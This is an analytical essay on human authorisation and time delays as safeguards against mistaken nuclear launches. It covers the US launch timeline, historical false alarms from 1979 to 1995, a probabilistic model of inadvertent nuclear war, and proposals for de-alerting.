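# Human Authorisation and Time Delays as Safeguards on Nuclear Weapons Between Hostile States

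## How a nuclear launch is authorised and how a safeguard can be lost

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has to prevent a launch that no leader ordered or that a leader ordered by mistake. Two safeguards do much to prevent such launches: a person must authorise the launch, and there must be time to check a warning of attack before anyone acts on it. Both carry little risk when tensions are low. They become riskier when a government thinks an enemy may strike first, because the strike could kill the person who holds the authority and destroy missiles that wait in their silos during the check. It is unclear whether states that reserve the launch decision for their top leaders can keep these safeguards under that fear, and how much the safeguards are worth if the other side shows no restraint.

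A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications it uses to decide on, order or prevent nuclear use. Most states disclose little about their systems, but the United States has disclosed enough for an outsider to follow a launch from beginning to end. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the US system has about 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space.

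### The American launch chain

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, that rule rests largely on policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. Neither Congress nor the military has to approve the order, and neither can overrule it.

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the command-and-control specialist Blair (2019) gives a minute-by-minute timetable of the process in the most hurried case, when Russia has fired missiles and the president wants to fire back before they land.

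| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the missile |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
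| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
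| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

Finding out whether the attack is real takes about half of the half-hour. The warning teams work at several sites, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Their satellites detect the heat from a missile's engines, which burn for only four to seven minutes. Before the teams treat the signal as an attack, they need a second source that works on a different physical principle, usually radar. The military calls this rule "dual phenomenology". Radar picks up the missiles only in mid-flight, so waiting for it takes several more minutes.

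People as well as machines assess whether an attack is under way. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes how analysts interpret the sensor data and weigh it against the international situation, since a massive attack is less believable in a time of calm than in the middle of a war. A conference of officials then compares the sources. These checks exist to catch false alarms, which the sensors have raised before.

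If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military adviser, should also join, though Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to connect in time and speak only if the president asks for their views. A military aide carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president picks a plan and reads out a personal code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon then sends a coded message half the length of a tweet, containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

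The crews are the last people in the chain. In the older Minuteman II system, an alarm sounded in the underground control centre, a coded message came over the loudspeakers, and the crew verified it and unlocked a small red safe. The whole sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. Crews work under a two-person rule, so that no single operator can launch. Submarine crews take longer, launching their first missiles about fifteen to twenty minutes after the order.

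Many people act in this chain, but only the president decides whether to launch. The officer who challenges the president for a code and the crew members who compare codes are checking that the order is genuine, not that it is wise. An officer could question whether an order was legal, but the Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Human authorisation therefore happens almost entirely at minute 17, when the president decides, and its value as a safeguard is limited by what the president has heard by then.

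A time delay is any physical or procedural step that lengthens the time between a warning or a launch decision and the launch itself. The wait for the radars is one example. The American chain has much less delay after the decision, with about five minutes between the president's order and the first missile leaving its silo. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the US command system, describes the electronic locks on the weapons as deliberate friction, but crews who hold the right codes get through them quickly. Commanders can recall a bomber, but nobody can recall or disable a ballistic missile in flight.

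### How many minutes there are

Decision time is the span between a credible warning and the last moment when crews could still carry out a launch order before the attack lands. By Blair's figures, that last moment comes at around minute 17, with very little slack, because the silos take until minute 27 to empty and the first warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30. It is harder to say when the warning becomes credible. The president has about thirteen minutes to decide if the satellite report at minute 4 is enough, but only about two if the president wants radar confirmation and it comes at minute 15.

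This probably explains why published estimates of how long the president would have differ so much. The Congressional Research Service reports a view among analysts that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms control scholar Lewis gives two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way. The two figures are compatible if they are measured from different starting points.

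All of this assumes a missile launched from Russian territory, which takes about thirty minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine close to the American coast could arrive in half that time. The president would still be deliberating when it landed, unless everyone moved much faster than in Blair's timetable. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected, in which case there would be no warning to check.

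Most paths to nuclear war would be slower than this. Shanahan, a retired air force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders in other scenarios might have days or weeks. But designers built the American chain for the fast case, which puts the most strain on the two safeguards.

### In the loop and on the loop

The American chain has a human in the loop, which means that no nuclear weapon can be launched unless a person decides to launch it. With a human on the loop, a machine acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. The two arrangements can look alike in ordinary operation, with the same person at the same screen. They differ when that person does nothing, whether from doubt, confusion, a broken communications line or death, because only the system with a human on the loop will then launch the weapons.

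Official language is looser than these definitions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which may or may not cover the work of sensors and analysts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), having a human in the loop has in practice meant that people verify the information the system gives them, deal with technical faults and decide whether to launch.

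Other governments may use these terms differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states have no agreed definition of either term. One government might equate human control with a human in the loop and another with a human on the loop, and none has fully specified which actions must be left to humans. Two rivals could therefore make the same promise but build systems that behave in opposite ways when the leader stops responding.

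### Always and never

Military planners want nuclear weapons to always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. Hays calls these requirements positive and negative control. The difficulty of meeting both at once is called the always/never dilemma.

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, the retired admiral Winnefeld (2019) distinguishes two failures according to whether the attack is real and whether the president launches. "Always" fails if the attack is real but the president holds back out of uncertainty, and "never" fails if the president launches in response to a false alarm. Some engineering reduces both risks, or at least reduces one without increasing the other. For example, a warhead design that resists accidental detonation does not weaken deterrence. Most procedural checks involve a trade-off, because every extra code,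 sensor or signature makes a wrongful launch less likely but adds a point where a genuine order could be delayed or blocked.

The same tension affects who should hold the authority. Under centralised control, only the top leadership can release nuclear weapons. This serves "never" well, because a rogue colonel or a panicking submarine captain has no valid order to act on. But it also gives an enemy more reason to attempt a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the communications they would use to order retaliation. The fewer people who can give the order, the more such a strike could achieve. Winnefeld, who once commanded the North American warning system, thinks even a small nuclear strike could threaten US command and control, which is a tempting target because it must work perfectly under time pressure.

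The United States has spent heavily on this problem. It keeps a modified Boeing 747 as an airborne command post for the president and the defence secretary, and other aircraft that relay orders to submarines. The law also fixes a line of succession, so there is always somebody with the right to decide. Chambers and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, while Winnefeld warns that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. Both can be right, because the law settles who the next president is, but someone still has to find that person, brief them and connect them to the forces within minutes.

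States with smaller command systems have fewer backups. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, observe that India and Pakistan have less infrastructure and place their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises the worry that losing a single site could disable the whole system.

Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Killing the leader then no longer prevents retaliation, so a decapitation strike gains the attacker much less. But more people can start a nuclear war, and they may have to judge whether the conditions hold while cut off from the capital and most sensors. In a practice close to predelegation, each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications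 fail. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent. A US president can in theory delegate the authority to release nuclear weapons, but is generally expected to approve a specific course of action personally.

Under predelegation, a human still decides whether to launch, but it is a different person with less information. A rule that requires only "a human" to decide would still be met.

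### Launch on warning and the second strike

A state that fears a first strike can also plan to launch on warning, which means launching a counter-attack on sensor evidence before any incoming warhead has exploded. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues consider misleading because the US missiles would leave before the attacking warheads exploded.

The pressure to launch on warning comes mostly from missiles in silos. An enemy knows where the silos are, and their owner can detect an incoming strike but cannot move the missiles out of the way. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off if there is enough notice. These submarines and bombers are the core of a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A president who is sure of that capability can accept losing the silos. Dumbacher's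 *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that current US policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and answer with the forces that remain.

Second-strike capability therefore lets a state delay a launch without losing its ability to retaliate. Chambers and colleagues report that US policy under several administrations has been not to rely on launch on warning. They think the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they regard as extremely unlikely. They still want to keep the option, because an attacker has less reason to strike missile silos if the missiles might be launched before the strike arrives.

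Even in this position, which is about as secure as a nuclear state can be, a surviving submarine cannot retaliate if nobody can send it an order. Chambers and colleagues concede that a president who feared for the command system, or did not expect to survive the attack, might feel pressed to launch before the system failed. The fear of decapitation can therefore bring back the time pressure that the submarines were supposed to remove.

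The pressure is worse for a state that depends on fewer weapons or more exposed ones. The Arms Control Association expects that if a rival showed it could find and destroy mobile launchers, a state relying on them might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

### Removal and bypass

Either safeguard can be lost in one of two ways. The first is removal, in which the state that owns the safeguard deliberately abolishes it or switches it off. For example, a state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has a long time delay built into its arsenal, because crews must bring the two together before anyone can launch. India has begun to put its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allow it to keep missiles on mobile launchers with their warheads already fitted. Some analysts cited by Su and colleagues read this as part of a move towards launch on warning. Wherever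 India keeps warheads fitted, it has chosen to give up that delay.

A bypass is a failure in which a safeguard remains formally in place but does not work, because of deception, intrusion, habit or a second route to launch. Suppose intruders break into the US warning network and insert false data showing an attack, a danger that Winnefeld takes seriously, as do Chambers and colleagues. The president still has sole authority, every code is valid and a human is in the loop throughout. If the checks do not detect the false data, the president authorises a launch against a country that has not attacked.

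An adversary can contribute to both the removal and the bypass of a safeguard. States usually give up a delay because they think the other side could destroy their weapons or leaders before it ran out, so a rival that stations missile submarines close offshore, or practises strikes on command posts, makes removal look prudent. An adversary can also cause a bypass, either through deliberate deception or without meaning to. Russia and China have both developed means of disrupting US satellites. If one of them blinded the infrared sensors during a conventional war, the rule requiring two independent sources could become impossible to satisfy when it was most needed, and officers would then have to trust a single source or wait for a second that was not coming.

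A state's safeguards govern only its own launches. A government that keeps every check in place is less likely to start a war by mistake, but it remains exposed to the mistakes of a rival that has dropped its own checks. Its caution may even make an enemy more confident about striking first.

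## False alarms from 1979 to 1995 and a model of the risk they pose

American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times, and each time people recognised the mistake before a launch. These alarms are the closest thing to a real test of the two safeguards, because people had to judge each warning within minutes and could have been wrong. But with no failures on record, it is hard to estimate how likely one is. Some researchers have therefore tried to calculate the risk from the far more numerous minor alarms that officers routinely resolve.

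### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

When a US sensor detects a possible missile, the command centres join a conference call, which can go through three levels. The first, a Missile Display Conference, is routine. The second, a Threat Assessment Conference, brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and triggers precautions, such as sending up airborne command posts. The third, a Missile Attack Conference, brings in the president. According to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, nobody had convened a Missile Attack Conference before 1980, and probably nobody has since.

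At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described the chill he felt as he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

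Five weeks later, on 9 November, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack got into the live warning display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the incident in a report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars, which were working normally, and the satellites detected none. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly and noticed the discrepancies within a minute. A Threat Assessment Conference ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes.

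By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). Some later accounts are more dramatic. Kimball (2019), for example, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces raised their alert level.

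The best-known story from this period comes from Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. By his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He still waited for confirmation. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November, but the hour and the number of missiles fit June better.

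A faulty computer chip that cost less than fifty cents caused the June alarms. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that its lines were working. These messages gave the number of missiles on their way, normally zero, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and ordered them to start the engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, but the false numbers kept returning. By 2:49 every command post regarded the data as wrong, but the Pentagon's duty officer still called a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first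 false reading.

The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of three days before, and bomber crews started their engines again. Podvig finds this response hard to excuse, since everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. He thinks the officers gave too much weight to random numbers on a screen and to their checklists, when the satellites and radars showed no attack.

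That is a mild case of bypass by habit, because people were present at every step but followed the procedure without making a separate decision. They took only reversible precautions, though, and the independent sensors gave them good grounds to stop. In both November and June, the error had entered after the sensors, so anyone who looked at the sensors' own data could see it. False data in the sensors themselves would have been much harder to spot.

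Brown warned Carter that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but assured him that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, he argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm, or if relations had been worse. Soviet tests also caused alarms themselves. In March 1980, a missile fired from near the Kurile Islands was predicted to land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A Threat Assessment Conference lasted five minutes, until it was clear that the missile had come down in Kamchatka.

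It was also unclear how Soviet officers interpreted American precautions. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet warning crews might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

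### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The alarm came at a bad time because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*), and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

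Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He thought the United States would open a war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars were more reliable and would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but they showed nothing unusual.

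The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is doubtful, because it assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Petrov had no say over launches, and his computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. At least three higher command centres would have assessed it, the last at the General Staff. Even if all of them had believed it, the General Staff would probably have issued only a preliminary command, which made the forces ready to retaliate but released no missile until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

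Petrov still deserves credit for his decision. It took courage to contradict the computers, because the satellites' designers took pride in having them assess the signals instead of people, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. But if this account of Soviet procedure is right, the main protection that night was the willingness to wait for explosions, and only a state confident of its second-strike capability can take the risk of waiting.

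### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that resembled a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. It was a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. After several minutes of tracking, it was clear the rocket was not heading for Russia.

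Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, know of no case except the 1995 rocket launch in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. They estimate that Russian leaders facing a real missile from a nearby submarine would most likely have had no usable decision time. The leaders had more time in 1995 only because the rocket was harmless and relations with the United States were fairly good.

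### From alarms to a yearly probability

The same three researchers, all at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch because it wrongly believed that the other had attacked. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It starts with the disaster and traces back the combinations of events that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen to cause the disaster, and add the rates of events that could each cause it alone.

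Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If a type of alarm occurs x times a year on average, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−xt).

The model's rates come from US figures for 1977 to 1983. In those seven years there were between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, about 143 on average. There were two Threat Assessment Conferences a year in three of the years and none in the other four. Podvig cites a Senate report of 1,500 to 2,000 display conferences a year in 1979–80, but fewer than 100 of those concerned a possible threat to North America. The model's lower figures probably include only those more serious conferences.

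An alarm becomes dangerous in the model if it passes through all three levels of conference. A Missile Display Conference normally leads to a Threat Assessment Conference only if a second type of sensor confirms the warning. But Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis, a display-level alarm still unresolved when time runs out also counts as a threat-level alarm. A fraction of threat-level alarms then lead to a Missile Attack Conference, where the leader decides how to respond.

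No American alarm is known to have gone that far, so there is no observed frequency to use. The researchers instead start by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the record. If something has happened in none of n opportunities, the result is the distribution

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n,

which has an average of 1/(n + 2). The more alarms officers have stopped, the lower the estimated chance that the next one gets past them. This has an odd side effect. Halving the assumed rate of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because it also removes some of the evidence that officers catch them.

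The same formula gives the chance that leaders launch. For calm periods, the researchers had one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket, so n = 1 and the average chance of a launch is one in three. They had no case for a crisis, so every probability from 0 to 1 remains equally likely and the average is one in two.

The last input is the chance of a crisis. The researchers think one crisis in fifty years is the most likely rate, which amounts to counting only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Their range runs from no crises at all to three in fifty years, and each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is then

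alarm rate × chance of promotion × chance that leaders launch,

summed over the types of alarm, and over calm and crisis. The researchers also included nuclear terrorism that one state might mistake for an attack by the other, but it added little. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges each time, so the result is a spread of probabilities and not a single figure.

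### What the minutes are worth

Barrett and colleagues divide launches in response to a warning of attack into two types. They use "launch on warning" when the decision is based on one type of sensor, either satellites or radar, and "launch under attack" when it requires both. Waiting for both catches more false alarms but leaves less time to decide. They assume that the two states require both types of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis.

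Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the decision times they used, which they took mostly from earlier work. The table shows the most likely value in minutes, with the range in brackets.

| State receiving the warning, and apparent source of the attack | Both types of sensor required (calm) | One type is enough (crisis) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 15.25 (8–22.5) | 20.25 (15–25.5) |
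| United States, submarine missiles | 0 (0–2.5) | 3.25 (0–5.5) |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Russia, submarine missiles | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

The American figures for land-based missiles look generous beside Blair's more recent timetable.

The model turns these minutes into a risk by assuming that officers resolve false alarms at a steady pace. If the average alarm takes y minutes to resolve, the chance that it is still unresolved after a decision time of w minutes is

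e^(−w/y).

For example, if y were 2 minutes, an alarm would have about a 0.7 percent chance of still being unresolved at the end of a ten-minute decision period and about a 22 percent chance at the end of a three-minute one. In the model, y lies between 1 and 6 minutes and is most likely 3.5. At 3.5 minutes, the chances rise to about 6 and 42 percent.

The difference matters more when alarms are frequent. At the average rate of 143 display conferences a year, a state would have about eight in a three-week crisis. If y is 2 minutes and officers have ten minutes for each alarm, the chance that at least one stays unresolved is about 5 percent. If they have three minutes, the chance is about 84 percent. All the safeguards are still in place in the second case, and a person still reviews every alarm, but officers would usually run out of time at least once.

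A crisis also weakens the requirement for two independent sources. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Blair that NORAD gave strategic intelligence, its general estimate of how likely an attack was, the same weight as satellites and radar. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a tense enough period, an adversary's threatening behaviour could therefore count as one source, and a false alarm from a single faulty sensor would then be enough to meet the requirement. In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as evidence of attack.

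### The results

In the main version of the model, the median yearly probability of a nuclear war started by a false alarm is 0.009. The mean is 0.02, and the middle 90 percent of the results run from 0.0002 to 0.07. If leaders would believe a warning only in a crisis, the median falls to 0.003 and the mean to 0.01.

At a yearly risk of 0.009, the chance of at least one such war in thirty years is about 24 percent, and at 0.003 it is about 9 percent. The same calculation for the two ends of the 90 percent range gives 0.6 percent and 89 percent, so quoting 24 percent alone hides how uncertain the estimate is.

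About half of the mean risk comes from crises, even though the assumed crises take up only 0.1% to 0.2% of the time. A safeguard that works in ordinary years but fails in a crisis would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

Barrett and colleagues then tested two ways to lower the risk. One was to keep missile submarines so far from the other side's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other was to keep forces at a lowered alert half of the time, on a schedule that the other side could not detect. These are the median yearly probabilities:

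| Measure | Leaders might launch in calm or crisis | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One state keeps its submarines back | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both states keep their submarines back | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One state lowers its alert half of the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both states lower their alert half of the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The researchers assume that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while a state's forces are off alert, so halving the time those forces spend on alert roughly halves the risk from that state.

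Moving the submarines gives officers who see a possible submarine missile many more minutes to find out that it is not real, though it does not prevent any false alarms. If American submarines stay far from Russia, Russian officers have more time to decide, and the United States benefits because Russia is less likely to attack it by mistake. Only Russia can lengthen American decision time in this way, by moving its own submarines.

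One side's deployments set the other side's decision time, so a government that wants more time for its own president depends on its adversary's restraint. A state that moves its submarines farther away must also convince the other side that it has done so. Barrett and colleagues point out that submarine positions are hard to verify, and that a state could exploit the belief that its submarines are distant to launch a surprise attack from close by. Even so, the estimated risk falls by nearly half when only one state moves its submarines. This gives a state reason to act without waiting for the other side, at least if its deterrent does not depend on short flight times.

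### How far to trust the numbers

The model uses only American data, which were already about thirty years old when it came out because NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues assume that Soviet and Russian procedures work in roughly the same way as American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Soviet commanders in 1983 would have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. If Russia still waits, the model's estimate of the risk from the Russian side is too high.

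The historical record is only a weak check on the total. The researchers assume that the present systems date from about 1975, which gives 37 years without a war of this kind. By a standard statistical test, that record rules out a yearly probability above 0.08 with 95 percent confidence, but it is consistent with both 0.009 and a risk a hundred times smaller.

The model's weakest input is the behaviour of leaders. Its average estimate of a one in three chance that a leader would launch in peacetime is based on a single harmless case and a starting assumption that every probability was equally likely. Brzezinski waited for confirmation even though he believed the attack was real, and a president who could rely on submarines to retaliate would have good reason to wait longer. If the true chance were one in a hundred, the estimated risk in calm periods would fall to about a thirtieth of its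 value. There is also no evidence in the record of how a leader would behave in the middle of a war, with command posts already under attack.

The time formula implies that very long alarms are extremely rare, but the researchers acknowledge that they had little data to check this. The June 1980 alarm lasted 32 minutes from the first false reading to the end of the conference. If alarms take 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, the formula implies that only about one in 9,000 should last that long, or about one every 65 years at the average American rate. The comparison is rough, because NORAD had judged the data false well before the conference ended, but it suggests that long alarms, which use up the decision time, are more common than the formula implies.

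Barrett and colleagues also treat the chance of a crisis as independent of what the two governments do, and alarms as independent of crises. But governments start, worsen and ease crises. During a crisis, they also fly more aircraft, move more missiles and interfere more with each other's sensors, which could produce more alarms just when officers have lowered their standard of evidence. The model probably understates the danger in this respect, and it omits many other ways a system could fail. However, the researchers think they probably overestimated some inputs, including the chance of a crisis.

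Earlier models were narrower or cruder. Barrett and colleagues reused alarm rates and a model of decision time from Marsh's work on the probability of accidental nuclear war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott calculated how likely a serious alarm was to remain unresolved during a crisis, but did not estimate the likelihood of a crisis. The cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated that deterrence fails from all causes at a rate of about one percent a year. That is close to Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone, but the agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the two estimates cover different risks and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

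Hellman's chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that a full analysis would require much more research, but that a simple approach can already show something about the size of the risk. The approach starts with extreme upper and lower bounds and narrows them until neither can easily move further. It does not require alarm rates or a theory of how leaders behave. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* records two estimates by Hellman, 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which differ by a factor of five.

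According to a Johns Hopkins APL volume on nuclear risk, Hellman's call for scientific bodies to study the failure rate of deterrence eventually led Congress to order a study from the US National Academies. The resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), concluded that a single number for the overall risk may have "little or no policy relevance". The committee reasoned that there is too little direct evidence and that adversaries adapt to whatever a state does. It also noted that Hellman's order-of-magnitude approach had not been widely tested. It considered narrower questions more useful, such as whether a communications link works as intended, or how much one option reduces the risk compared with another.

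By that standard, the comparison of submarine positions is more useful than the 0.009 figure. The model multiplies every row of the results table by the chance that leaders launch, so an error in that chance largely cancels when comparing rows. The comparison still depends on other guesses, especially the share of false alarms that would look like submarine missiles. The researchers had no data on this share and allowed anything from none to all.

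Two of the three researchers later co-wrote *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018), which covers many more routes to war. It does not give a probability because that would have required more detailed analysis than one paper could include.

The US government does not appear to have filled the gap. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found few official assessments of the overall risk of nuclear war. Strategic Command makes a qualitative judgement of whether deterrence might fail for each nuclear-armed adversary. It updates these assessments daily and sends the defence secretary a weekly summary, but they exclude inadvertent and accidental launches.

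## Proposals to lengthen the time for decision

Since the end of the Cold War, retired officers, scientists and arms control researchers have proposed many ways to give American and Russian leaders more than a few minutes to decide. Barrett and colleagues tested two of them in their model, keeping submarines back and lowering alert half of the time, and both reduced the estimated risk of a mistaken launch. But the model left out deliberate attacks, and critics of these proposals worry mainly that a state that needs longer to fire its weapons may look easier to attack.

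Most proposals are forms of de-alerting, which means reversible changes to weapons or procedures that make a quick launch impossible. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010), a survey of the debate by a former US nonproliferation envoy, describes the aim as a delay longer than an incoming missile's flight time. By the time anyone could launch, the leader would know whether the warning had been true, because any incoming warheads would already have exploded.

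### Delays that bind the weapon

Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists the main suggestions for delaying a launch through changes to hardware. Technicians could pin open the safety switch in a Minuteman silo, so that launch signals from outside never reach the missile, or cover the silo with several metres of soil. Submarines could sail without the electronic inverters fitted to their missile tubes. Technicians could also take out a missile's guidance unit or the tritium that boosts its warhead, or remove the warhead and store it elsewhere.

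These measures restrain a president as well as a rogue crew. If the president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the order will be valid but the missile will not be able to fly, so safety no longer depends on good judgement under pressure.

That matters to Blair, whom the National Security Archive (2019) describes as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. As Ford summarises the argument, even if both countries officially plan to wait, leaders who fear for their command links would still feel pressure to launch as long as the weapons allowed it. Sagan adds that fast-reacting systems have little slack, so operators cannot improvise when something unexpected happens. A physical delay restores some of that slack.

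De-alerting has a partial precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all American bombers off daily alert, and crews unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons. The United States also took older missiles off alert. Ford points out that many of the weapons taken off alert that year were due for scrapping anyway, and that both Washington and Moscow kept powerful missile forces ready to fire. The episode shows that de-alerting is physically possible, but not that a state can safely have nothing on alert.

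Many later proposals would leave about 500 warheads on alert on each side and put the rest in reserve. Podvig, a Russian arms control researcher, calculated what a surprise attack would do to forces of that size in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006). He found that fewer Russian missiles would survive than in the larger force of 2005, so Russia would have as much reason as before to launch on warning and would still have 500 warheads ready to launch. He assumed that Russia would cut its forces in line with its existing practice. More missiles would survive if Russia spread its warheads over more missiles or kept more submarines at sea, but its military had already rejected most such changes.

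### Delays that bind only the procedure

Other proposals change the orders but not the weapons. The simplest is to stop launching on warning. Phillips argues in *No Launch on Warning* that this alone could reduce the risk of a purely accidental war almost to zero. Two retired generals, the American James Cartwright and the Russian Vladimir Dvorkin, urged their countries to do this, according to Common Dreams' *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2015).

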